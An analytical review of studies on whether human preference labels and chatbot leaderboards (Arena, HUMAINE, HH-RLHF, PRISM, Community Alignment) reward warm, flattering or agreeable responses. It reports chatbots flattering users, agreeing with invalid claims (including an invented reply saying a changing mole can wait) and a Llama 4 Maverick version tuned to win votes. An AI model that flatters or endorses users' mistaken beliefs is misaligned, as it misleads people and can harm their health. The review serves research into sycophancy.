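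A small average effect could also hide a split between people who like warmth and people who strongly dislike it. If half of voters preferred the friendlier response and half the cooler one, the table would show no effect of friendliness, even though it was deciding votes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, offers some support for this possibility. It models Arena users' choices and finds that their tastes differ mainly over features such as tone, readability, verbosity and formatting.

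The two analyses agree on more than their headlines suggest. Arena's voters respond more to length than to any affective feature, and they modestly prefer enthusiasm. There is no good evidence that they reward politeness.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that dropped under sentiment control. Arena's visitors had been voting on a different version from the one Meta released to the public on 5 April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said the version tested on its site was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of its contests.

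To find out how the two versions differed, Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and had their judge compare each response with the published Arena one. Strength here measures how consistently one version shows more of a trait than the other, not how people voted. The strength for enthusiasm was 0.95, meaning the judge found the Arena version more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. The judge also found it friendlier (0.92), more empathetic (0.84) and more likely to compliment the user's question (0.92), but less formal and slightly worse at following the output format the user asked for.

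This suggests that voters may prefer warmth, because the model tuned to win votes was much more affectionate than the one Meta released to the public. But its responses were also longer (0.97) and used more bold type (0.96), both of which Arena's voters favour. Meta may have aimed for warmth because it wins votes, or the warmth may have come along with the length. We can't tell which from this comparison, because nearly every trait changed at once.

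### HUMAINE: a small reward for flattery

HUMAINE uses recruited raters rather than website visitors. The run Prolific reports, through June 2026, covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 members of the public in Britain and the United States. Raters talk to two models about whatever matters to them, compare the models on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and ethics, and then choose an overall winner.

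There are reasons for caution. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it benefits if people conclude that human judgement is worth measuring carefully. It published the report itself, without peer review. LLM judges scored the features of the conversations, which Prolific doesn't release, so nobody outside the company can repeat the scoring with a different judge.

The main results are odds ratios for a lead of one standard deviation on each feature. The last column converts the within-model figure into a chance of winning between evenly matched models:

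| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | – | 1.31 | 57% |
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fit to the user's situation | – | 1.21 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Substance here means how far the judge thought the response achieved the user's goal. It overlaps with correctness but differs from it, because a judge could think a confident wrong answer achieved the goal. On the log scale, the within-model effect of substance is about twice that of sycophancy.

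Sycophancy and substance are almost uncorrelated (0.04), and controlling for substance leaves the sycophancy effect unchanged, so it is less likely that the judge was rating responses as flattering because they were good. Length can't explain the effect either, because longer responses lost slightly more often than they won.

That last result is the reverse of the pattern in Arena's data, and it's not obvious why. HUMAINE covers newer models, many of which write long responses, and its raters complained about "walls of text". They were also judging whole conversations, where padding might grow more tiresome with each turn. Prolific thinks people reward information rather than word count, but Arena's voters presumably want information too.

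Prolific also reports that the better-calibrated response, whose confidence better matched what it could support, was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). Similarly, in the 2024 Arena sample, responses that made more confident statements won about 61% of the time, while those that expressed more uncertainty won about 41%. Neither study measured reassurance, but these results suggest that a confident "nothing to be afraid of" might do well.

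The report gives no odds ratio for warmth itself. Prolific's measure of sycophancy includes unearned praise and agreement, so a response could be kind throughout and still score low for sycophancy. Prolific says that the leading models all handle tone well enough, and that engagement and completeness set the best apart. Engagement has the largest within-model effect of any feature, and its odds ratio is still 1.23 after controlling for substance. Prolific treats engagement as a sign of quality, distinct from agreeableness. But an LLM judge could easily score a warm response as an engaged one, and some of the effect would then be due to warmth.

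Prolific's account of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, contains a hint that people prefer warmer chatbots. Judges gave these models top marks for helpfulness and completeness, but the models finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific says that they come across as careful and clinical, and that people prefer a response that "feels alive".

### How often does substance beat flattery?

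Prolific's main claim is that its raters reward substance over surface by about 2.5 to 1. It counts a "taste win" when the more effective response wins without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when the less effective response wins while being longer or more flattering. The ratio of taste wins to cheap wins is 2.49, with a 95% interval from 2.39 to 2.60.

The ratio leaves out many votes. For example, if a response is both more effective and more flattering, its win counts as neither kind. Prolific reports that surface qualities decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025, and that taste wins exceeded cheap wins by about ten percentage points. If those surface contests are the cheap wins, the two kinds together made up only about a quarter of all contests. The ratio therefore compares two clear-cut minorities of contests, and doesn't show that substance matters 2.5 times as much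 as flattery.

By 2026 the gap had narrowed to about six points, and the share of comparisons decided on surface qualities had risen towards 9%. Prolific found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic than older ones. It attributes the trend to models becoming more alike in substance, so that flattery or length decides more of the comparisons.

All of these features together predict the winner only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To improve on this, Prolific had an LLM judge read both responses and pick the winner, which changed the accuracy by about one point. It also had a model explain people's actual choices, and turned those explanations into new features, such as whether a response commits to a recommendation. When the model scored these features without being told who had won, predictions got 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing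 only because the model had already seen which response won. Someone who sees that a winning response is kind and concludes that kindness won the vote could be making the same mistake.

### One overall impression

Raters' answers on the four scales and their overall choice mostly move together, although a rater could prefer one model's manner and the other's competence. Prolific ran a factor analysis, a method for finding hidden variables that would explain why people's answers are correlated. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variance across the five ratings.

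Prolific calls this a halo effect, and it may well be one. But ratings would also rise together if one model really were better at everything, and factor analysis can't distinguish the two explanations. It also can't show which impression came first, since raters might credit a kind response with competence or a competent response with a good manner. So a high score for trust or task performance is poor evidence that a rater judged those things independently of tone.

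The match between this 65% and the 66% limit on prediction seems likely to be a coincidence, although Prolific suggests it probably isn't. The two percentages are on different scales, because guessing at random gets half of the winners right while explaining none of the variance, so there is no reason they should agree.

People's ratings on the separate scales sometimes disagree, and Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how closely those ratings matched the overall choice. In about 42%, which it calls sweeps, every scale favoured the overall winner, except for at most one tie. In about 41%, some scales favoured the winner and the others were tied. In the remaining 17%, at least one scale favoured the loser. People also rated how likely they were to use the winner again, from 1 to 5, and averaged 4.52 after a sweep and 4.27 when at least one scale had favoured the loser.

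In some of these votes, people chose the friendlier response even though it had accomplished less, which is the clearest sign of a preference for warmth in the whole report. Models that tend to win on style attracted comments such as "more like a person" and "brought me to tears". Prolific says these wins disappear when the rater's decision depends on accuracy, but doesn't say how common they are.

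People are fairly consistent in how they judge. Among 9,681 raters with at least two votes, a person who had shown a pattern once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. Prolific also grouped the 2,386 raters with five or more votes into five types. About 40% usually decided on a few of the scales, about 27% usually preferred one model on every scale, and the rest fell into three smaller groups, one especially sensitive to trust. Prolific acknowledges that the types describe these ratings and so can't be used to predict them.

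Age, country, education and ethnicity explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge chatbots, but small differences can still affect a ranking when thousands of votes are added up. Models that Prolific considers strong on style ranked three to four places higher in Britain than in the United States, while some that it considers strong on substance did better with Americans.

### A ranking without the flattery

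To see whether flattery distorts its leaderboard, Prolific built a second one, called the taste board, that ranks the models after removing the estimated advantage they get from sycophancy, length and unsupported confidence. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.99.

Prolific's explanation is that the models that flatter most were already near the bottom. That is hard to reconcile with the high pooled odds ratio for sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that an odds ratio of 1.12 is too small to move most models past their neighbours in the ranking. The taste board also depends on the same LLM judges, so it can't remove flattery they didn't detect.

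Even with a correlation of 0.99 across 51 models, some models changed rank. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall agrees with what Findeis and colleagues found by a different method, which is that it complimented users' questions far more than GPT-4o did, with a strength of 0.55, or 0.49 with a Claude model as judge. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complimented users about as often as GPT-4o and ranks third on both of Prolific's boards.

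## Do the labels in published training datasets reward warmth?

The evidence so far suggests that the labels reward warmth a little at most. Most of that evidence comes from two public collections of labels by paid raters. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless") by 2022, and participants from around the world produced PRISM in late 2023. Researchers have analysed both collections more than once, and their results seem to conflict, since politeness appears to be rewarded in PRISM but not in HH-RLHF. Differences in what each analysis counted as tone and what it held constant explain much of this conflict.

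### A ceiling on each feature in HH-RLHF

In the best-known analysis of HH-RLHF, Sharma and colleagues (2023) drew 15,000 random pairs from the dataset's helpfulness part and used GPT-4's answers about each pair to predict which response the crowdworker had preferred. Their regression covered 23 features, including friendliness, politeness, empathy and optimism.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%. The two may get different pairs right, but the regression's short list of features evidently leaves out little that a far larger model could use to predict choices from the text.

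With everything else equal, a lead on any one feature, including friendliness, politeness or empathy, raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to at most about 56%, an odds ratio of about 1.27. Raters somewhat preferred truthful responses, and they also preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, even when Sharma and colleagues left out a different sixth of the data each time or hid features from the regression to imitate an unmeasured confounder. Authoritativeness predicted choices better in some of these reruns. The researchers do not give friendliness, politeness or empathy similar prominence in their discussion.

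The ceiling applies to each feature separately, but a warm response usually leads on several, so effects that look negligible alone can add up to a noticeable preference for warmth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendliness, politeness, empathy and optimism each raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52%, which is 0.08 in log odds. A response that led on all four would gain 0.32, raising its chance to 58%.

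The method also pulls small effects towards zero. Sharma and colleagues used a Bayesian regression, which starts from an assumption about how large the effects are likely to be, called a prior, and revises it as the data come in. Their prior was a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak centred on zero, with a scale $b$ of 0.01. They chose that scale because it predicted held-out choices well. A narrow prior like this is sensible for prediction, but it treats every effect as doubtful until a lot of pairs support it. As a rough guide, it reduces a coefficient by

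$$\frac{1}{b} \times \frac{4}{n} = \frac{400}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs in which the two responses differ on the feature. (This assumes that the features are unrelated and the choices are close.) If one response was more empathetic in a quarter of the 15,000 pairs, $n$ would be 3,750 and the reduction about 0.11. A true win rate of 53% for the more empathetic response would then come out at 51% or less. That is about the size of the advantage friendlier responses had in the 2024 Arena sample, so this regression could easily have missed a preference for warmth as strong as the one on Arena.

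The results also depend on how accurate GPT-4's labels were. The researchers checked labels by hand, got similar results with Claude 2, and argued that occasional errors matter little in a large dataset. A large dataset does make an estimate more precise, but random mislabelling still biases a feature's estimated effect towards zero, however many pairs there are. If GPT-4 tended to see good responses as friendly, the bias would instead inflate the estimated effect of friendliness.

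### What a correlation of 0.017 means

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) also analyzed HH-RLHF and found almost no correlation between tone and preference. They used the whole dataset of 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, including the labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers' preference for a response had a correlation of 0.017 with its sentiment score and −0.007 with its politeness markers (words and phrases that signal courtesy).

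Their other measures show slightly more warmth in the chosen responses. They sorted the responses by emotion and found that "joy" was the most common in both groups. The chosen responses had a little more joy and love, and the rejected ones had a little more anger. The rejected group also contained slightly more of the most toxic responses.

Half the responses in the dataset are chosen and half are rejected, so a correlation of 0.017 means that the chosen ones scored about 0.034 standard deviations higher on sentiment. This doesn't show that raters ignored sentiment, because the correlation pools responses to every prompt. It includes both a cheerful reply about a birthday party and a sombre one about a funeral, although no rater had to choose between them. Raters chose between two responses to the same prompt, and the correlation doesn't show how much those two usually differ in sentiment.

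The estimates here assume that the gaps in sentiment between paired responses follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those gaps is as large as that of the whole dataset, an average lead of 0.034 means that the more positive response wins about 51% of the time. But the subject of a conversation probably fixes much of its sentiment, so the two responses may be quite similar. If the standard deviation of the gaps is only a fifth as large, the same lead means a win rate of about 57%. A correlation of 0.017 is consistent with either rate.

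The scores may also include text that the two responses share. In the sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print, both columns contain the whole conversation, not just the final reply. They report that chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and they detect refusals in about 72% of both. Those figures look more like whole conversations than single replies. If they calculated sentiment and politeness on whole conversations, most of the text they compared was identical in the two columns, so the correlations were bound to be tiny.

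One sample row shows that a sentiment score can be a poor measure of warmth. A user says that they feel much better when they get drunk. The rejected reply opens with "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and asks how the user feels when they don't drink. The chosen reply suggests that the user drinks to calm down when stressed, and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rejected reply is more cheerful, but most people would probably find the chosen reply more caring, even though it contains the word "stressed" and doesn't express gladness. Both columns also include an earlier turn in which the model calls drinking a lot "a great plan", which adds the same cheerful wording to each.

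Oprea and Bâra argue that features with weak effects on their own can still matter in combination. In support, they found that reward models predicted preferences better when given four extra scores (length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt). They did not include sentiment or politeness, so it remains unknown whether tone would also help.

These correlations are consistent with the regression on the same dataset, because a modest preference for friendly or empathetic responses could produce both a 2-point effect in the regression and a correlation near zero here. Sharma and colleagues' analysis is the better guide to HH-RLHF because they asked a judge to compare two responses to the same message, which is much closer to what the crowdworkers did.

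### PRISM: little room for tone

PRISM allows a stricter test. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these responses, from 7,978 conversations with 1,396 people born in 75 countries. They compared responses only within a conversation, so a reply about a funeral was never compared with a reply about a birthday party. This removes the main weakness of a pooled correlation.

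Two of their twelve features concern tone. One is a sentiment score from a rule-based program designed for social media posts. The other is a count of validation phrases, such as "great question", "I completely understand", "you are right" and "thank you for sharing". The list of phrases also includes routine courtesies such as "I am happy to", but no condolences or expressions of concern.

The features that Chen and colleagues report in most detail are these. Each figure is the change in rating when a response has one standard deviation more of the feature than the others in its conversation:

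| Feature | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association of the twelve features, stronger than positive sentiment or validation phrases. For scale, the gap between the best and worst response in a typical conversation was 52 points. The researchers repeatedly name length, formatting and refusals as the features that people reward or punish without being asked about them, but they don't include sentiment or validation.

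Other results from the study show that tone can explain only a small part of the ratings. A formula using only the model and the screen position explains 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding length, lists, refusals, sentiment and validation raises that to 23.1%. Sentiment and validation share this 3.6-point increase with the other added features, including the one with the largest coefficient in the study. In the 17,908 same-model pairs from later in the conversations, a formula using all twelve features predicted the preferred response only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

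Adjusting for the model could hide some of the benefit of warmth, but tone also explains very little of the preference in same-model pairs, where differences between models play no part.

PRISM can also be used to check for a halo effect, in which praise and understanding make a response seem more competent. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening response on seven qualities, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. If there were a halo effect, responses with more praise and understanding should have scored higher on these. Chen and colleagues found that length was the strongest correlate of perceived factuality, at 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. Lists and headings were the strongest correlate of perceived helpfulness, at 0.07, and coherence was the strongest correlate of perceived safety, at 0.04. Neither sentiment nor validation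 was the strongest correlate of any of the seven qualities, so any halo effect from kind wording was smaller than these already small associations. These results call for caution because participants rated only the response they liked best and most of their ratings were high, which leaves less variation for any feature to explain.

Participants also rated how much each of the seven qualities had influenced their choice. These ratings had no reliable relationship with how positive the chosen response was (0.005) or how much validation it contained (−0.015). But the seven qualities did not include kindness, friendliness or tone, so participants who chose a response because it was kind had no way to report that.

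As on Arena, a weak average effect could hide opposing preferences among participants. Chen and colleagues looked for stable differences in how much weight each participant gave to each feature. The five largest differences concerned length, refusals, coherence, the density of numbers and names, and lists. People in PRISM disagree more consistently about answer length than about the amount of praise. But with a median of six conversations per person, the study could easily have missed a smaller divide over tone.

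The responses are the main limitation. Their median length was 57 words, which leaves little room for sympathy after answering the question, and 12.9% of them stopped mid-sentence because the models had a length limit. The models also date from 2023, well before the more effusive chatbots of 2025.

### Polite, but not chatty

Findeis and colleagues got a clearer result from the same dataset, PRISM, by having their LLM judge compare responses. They found that participants preferred politer and less casual language. Like Arena's voters, the participants also preferred longer, more confident and more factually correct responses, but politeness had no detectable effect on Arena's votes.

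The topics of the conversations may explain the difference. PRISM's designers asked participants to hold some conversations about their values and others about a controversial topic. These two kinds make up about 61% of the conversations Chen and colleagues analysed. A person discussing abortion or religion with a chatbot has more reason to care about courtesy than someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

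The comparison may also overstate the effect of politeness, because the politer models may have been better in other ways and the strength measure doesn't adjust for model quality. PRISM's 21 models varied a lot. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 670 responses of fewer than three words, most of them one-word answers from a single model. Refusals may lead the comparison to understate the effect, because many begin with an apology, which a judge may count as polite, and PRISM's participants marked refusals down. So the true effect could be larger or smaller than the comparison suggests.

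The preference for less casual language seems more robust because it also appears elsewhere. In MultiPref, another published dataset, both expert and non-expert raters favoured more formal language. Kyrychenko and colleagues scored PRISM with a trained classifier and found that people preferred reasoning and nuance but marked down personal stories. Such stories can make a chatbot sound friendly, but they are usually untrue.

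*HumT DumT* reports a similar result. In the preference data it covers, people tended to choose the less human-like response, except when the user had only offered a greeting. The exception makes sense because a greeting needs only a friendly reply. Human-like responses also tended to be warm, which might suggest that people dislike warmth.

That doesn't follow, because two correlations that share a variable say very little about the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-likeness has a correlation of 0.7 with warmth and −0.1 with being preferred. If $\rho$ is the first of these and $r$ the second, the correlation between warmth and being preferred can lie anywhere in the range

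$$r\rho \pm \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(1 - \rho^2)}$$

which here runs from about −0.78 to 0.64. People may dislike something else about human-like responses, such as slang or a pretence of having a body and a past. "I went through the same thing at your age" is warm and human-like, but it is absurd from a chatbot. "That sounds exhausting" is warm too, and claims nothing about the speaker. A rater who disliked the first reply might well be happy with the second.

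Together, these results suggest that paid raters like a courteous, fairly formal assistant that doesn't pretend to be a friend. That is a preference about tone, but politeness is different from warmth, since a bank's letter refusing a loan can be polite without being warm.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the four analyses whose measures and controls can be compared directly:

| Dataset | Analysis | Measure of tone | Held constant | Result |
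|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4's comparisons of friendliness, politeness, empathy and optimism | Prompt, truthfulness and the other features | At most about 6 points for any one feature |
| HH-RLHF, all | Oprea and Bâra | Sentiment score | Nothing | Correlation of 0.017 |
| HH-RLHF, all | Oprea and Bâra | Politeness markers | Nothing | Correlation of −0.007 |
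| PRISM | Chen and colleagues | Sentiment score and validation phrases | Prompt, rater, model, screen position and the other features | Weaker than length |
| PRISM | Findeis and colleagues | LLM judge's comparisons of politeness and casual language | Prompt and rater | Politer and less casual responses preferred |

The findings on politeness seem to conflict mostly because the studies measured it differently. Oprea and Bâra counted courteous words, whereas Findeis and colleagues asked a judge which of two whole responses was more polite. A response that disagrees tactfully about religion may contain no "please" or "thank you", so counting courteous words would miss its politeness, but a judge would still recognise it. Since nobody has applied both measures to both datasets, we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the raters.

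Holding truthfulness or length constant also shrinks the estimate for tone if warm responses are longer and better. But the correlations from HH-RLHF are even smaller, and they have no controls. Controls are therefore probably not the main explanation, which strengthens the suspicion that the pooling and the shared text have hidden part of the effect.

Politeness had some positive effect on preferences in PRISM but no measurable effect in HH-RLHF. This may be because HH-RLHF raters saw smaller differences in politeness. Both responses in an HH-RLHF pair came from Anthropic's own early models, which were similarly polite, while a PRISM participant could compare up to four models from different developers.

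The range of tone in the responses also limits what either dataset can show about present-day chatbots. Nobody who labelled HH-RLHF or PRISM had to choose between a plain answer and a gushing one like those the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick produced in 2025. None of these analyses measured reassurance either, and few of the conversations were likely to call for it, so it remains unknown how the same raters would have judged a soothing answer to a frightened person's question. A developer who trains on these labels will probably teach a model to write longer answers and to agree with the user.

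## Is it the warm tone or the agreement that raters reward?

In studies that measured both, agreement is more strongly associated with raters' preferences than warmth is. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of preference in Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF, and it had a clearly higher win rate than friendliness in the 2024 Arena sample. But a response often both sounds warm and agrees with the user, so a rater who picks it could be rewarding either quality.

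### Three more answers about the mole

Agreement itself needs dividing, because a response can accept a person's feeling without accepting their claim. Suppose the person with the changing mole writes that they are nervous about it but think it can wait until the spring check-up. One answer has kind wording and nothing else:

"Thank you for writing. A mole that changes shape needs an examination soon, so please book an appointment this week. I hope it goes smoothly, and take good care of yourself."

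Another validates the feeling, without kind wording and without endorsing the claim:

"Nervousness is a normal reaction to a changing mole. It should not wait until spring. Book an appointment this week."

A third endorses the claim and does nothing else:

"Correct. It can wait until the spring check-up."

The third answer is the coldest in tone and the only dangerous one. Validating the feeling even works against endorsing the claim here, because a good reason to be nervous is also a good reason not to wait. Raters would choose the first answer if they liked only kind wording, and the third if they liked endorsement. A model trained on labels that favor the first answer would learn to be polite.

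If the person had written that they ought to see a doctor this week, agreeing would have been the right answer. A preference for agreement is therefore worrying only if raters still show it when the user is wrong. To test that, researchers need to know whether the user was wrong.

### Asking a model for more sycophancy

Many measures of sycophancy combine all three. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, show what can happen when they do. They had a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer 25 prompts in a neutral way. Each prompt described a person and asked a multiple-choice question that such a person would probably want answered a certain way. The model then rewrote its answer three times to be more and more sycophantic, and three times in the opposite direction. That made seven levels and 175 responses, which an LLM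 judge scored from 0 to 4 on seven attributes. These are five of them:

| Attribute | Level −3 | Neutral | Level +1 | Level +3 | Rise per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.85 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.00 | 1.60 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.04 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 0.82 |
| Belief conformity | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Politeness | 0.12 | 2.48 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

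As the rewrites became more sycophantic, flattery rose almost six times as fast as belief conformity (how much the response agrees with the user's beliefs). Past the neutral level, belief conformity rose only slightly and then fell, so the most sycophantic rewrites agreed with the user less than the neutral answers did. Politeness peaked at the neutral level. The extreme rewrites call the user a supreme being, and some include stage directions for kneeling, which is flattering, but most people wouldn't call it polite.

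No human raters took part, so these scores don't measure what people prefer, and they come from one small model with only 25 responses at each level. They do suggest that a researcher who prompts a model for a "more sycophantic" version of a response may get mostly flattery, and that an overall sycophancy score may mostly measure flattery too. When a judge scored these same responses for sycophancy from −10 to 10, the neutral ones averaged 6.0 and the next level 9.7, although belief conformity had hardly changed. Prolific's sycophancy score also mixed unearned praise with agreement, so the small advantage Prolific found could come from either.

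People can distinguish agreement from flattery and enthusiasm. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people in three samples each read a conversation between a chatbot and a user and rated the chatbot. Factor analysis sorted the final set of ratings into three groups, which were uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). The three were related but distinct, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62 in the second sample.

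Excitement was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot, obsequiousness with unfavourable opinions, and uncritical agreement with mixed opinions. The excitement result fits Arena voters' modest preference for enthusiasm. The obsequiousness result is harder to interpret because people who enjoy a compliment are unlikely to call it excessive. Rehani and colleagues also found a consistent link between sycophancy and perceived empathy, so even readers who can distinguish the two tend to see them in the same chatbots.

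### A grader that checks whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built an LLM grader that accounts for the validity of the user's claims. It first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. "Unsupported" means that good evidence is lacking, "contested" means that informed people disagree, and "unverifiable" means that the claim concerns something like a private experience. The grader then rates how the response treats each claim on a seven-point scale of agreeability, from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6).

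Fixed rules combine the two labels. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. The belief that the mole can wait is invalid, so "Correct. It can wait" would score 6 and count as inappropriate agreement. The other two answers would both score near 0 despite their different tone, because the grader is designed to count supportive language only when it endorses the claim or leaves it unchallenged.

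To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses for inappropriate agreement, discussed the cases they disagreed on, and took the majority view. The grader matched the majority label on 275 responses, or 92%. In the other 24, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement but the majority did not. The grader also matched 92 of 99 further examples whose labels five experts had agreed on.

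Those checks support the yes-or-no label, but the main results use the seven-step scale, which looks less reliable. The researchers had two other models grade many of the same response pairs. Any two graders gave the same answer about which response was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. If the grading errors are random, they make the raters' preference for agreement look smaller than it is.

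### How often the more agreeable response wins

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. Community Alignment's annotators chose one of four responses, so each choice there gives three pairs. The gap below is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column follows from those two shares:

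| Dataset | Pairs | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders. It ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

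Dividing this gap by 100 gives the same measure of strength that Findeis and colleagues calculated, so the two can be compared. In the Arena data, agreeability has a strength of about 0.09 here. In Findeis and colleagues' sample, the strength was 0.04 for agreement, 0.02 for friendliness and 0.16 for length. Part of the difference between the two agreement figures comes from the method. Findeis and colleagues' judge recorded a difference in agreement in only 11% of pairs, while the Meta grader recorded one in 48%, because it used a seven-step scale and skipped conversations in which the user made no claim.

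The gap differs slightly between HH-RLHF and Arena, but in both datasets the more agreeable response won 59% of the time when the two responses differed in agreeability. This preference is modest, about the same size as the one for enthusiasm in the earlier Arena sample.

### Do raters reward agreement with mistakes?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data does not broadly teach models to flatter users. They argue that the preference for agreement is weak, varies between datasets, and is often largest where agreeing is appropriate. These are some of the gaps for different kinds of claim:

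| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
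| Unsupported, about the user's own character | – | – | −7.7 |

HH-RLHF fits their reading fairly well, because its crowdworkers preferred agreement much more when the user was right than when the user had made an invalid moral claim. Community Alignment fits it even better, because its annotators leaned slightly against agreement in several of the doubtful cases.

Arena doesn't fit this pattern, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where raters preferred the more agreeable response far more often than the less agreeable one. An example of such a claim might be that a partner deserves the silent treatment for forgetting a birthday. The researchers report any slice with more than 100 comparisons and give no margins of error, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. If a slice had only 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance could move its figure by about 13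 points either way. The HH-RLHF and Community Alignment figures for these claims would then be indistinguishable from zero, but Arena's would not.

The yes-or-no labels allow a more direct test. Preferred responses were more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers take these small gaps as further evidence that the signal is weak. But in 80% to 87% of pairs, both responses received the same label, and those pairs say nothing about what raters prefer. Among the rest, the pattern looks different:

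| When only one response... | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed inappropriately, it won | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| pushed back inappropriately, it won | 41% | 26% | 39% |

In HH-RLHF, the response that wrongly agreed won 58% of the time, almost as often as agreeable responses in general (59%). The preference was a little weaker in Arena and absent in Community Alignment. Each dataset has more than 2,500 of these pairs, so chance can't explain the preference in HH-RLHF and Arena.

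The grader tends to label agreement inappropriate where people don't. It applied that label to 42% of the responses that all three graders scored, compared with 31% for the stricter of the other two. Some of the wins attributed to inappropriate agreement may therefore belong to responses that agreed for good reason.

The second row partly supports the researchers' reading. Responses that wrongly contradicted a valid claim lost about three times out of four among Arena's voters. Part of the general preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

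The gap also varied with whether the user seemed to want validation or to invite criticism, which the grader judged from each message. Among Arena users who had made a valid claim, the gap was 21.8 points if they seemed closed to criticism and 13.4 if they seemed open to it. Open Arena users who had made an invalid claim slightly preferred to hear that they were wrong, with a gap of −3.5. In Arena the person who asked also votes, so some voters reward the kind of response they were looking for. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the gap for open users with invalid claims favored agreement, by 6.7 and 4.1 points.

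Higher stakes don't reliably make raters more careful. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The conversations also differ in other ways, so stakes may not be the cause. But if raters do favor agreement most when a mistake would do the most harm, that would be bad for people with medical questions, such as whether a mole is dangerous.

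Community Alignment also has this problem. Among its annotators in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1, but this rests on 375 pairs from about 125 choices and could easily be noise. The same group's gap for contested beliefs about the user's own character was −14.2, from 267 pairs. Three of the Meta researchers also co-wrote the paper that introduced Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it would be good to see it repeated elsewhere.

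Arena and HH-RLHF both contain a modest preference for responses that agree with mistaken users, but there is little evidence here that people's labels reward agreement with anything. The researchers also point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reasons and still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded. Their audit can't show whether this happens, because the model they trained learned from an LLM judge rather than from these labels.

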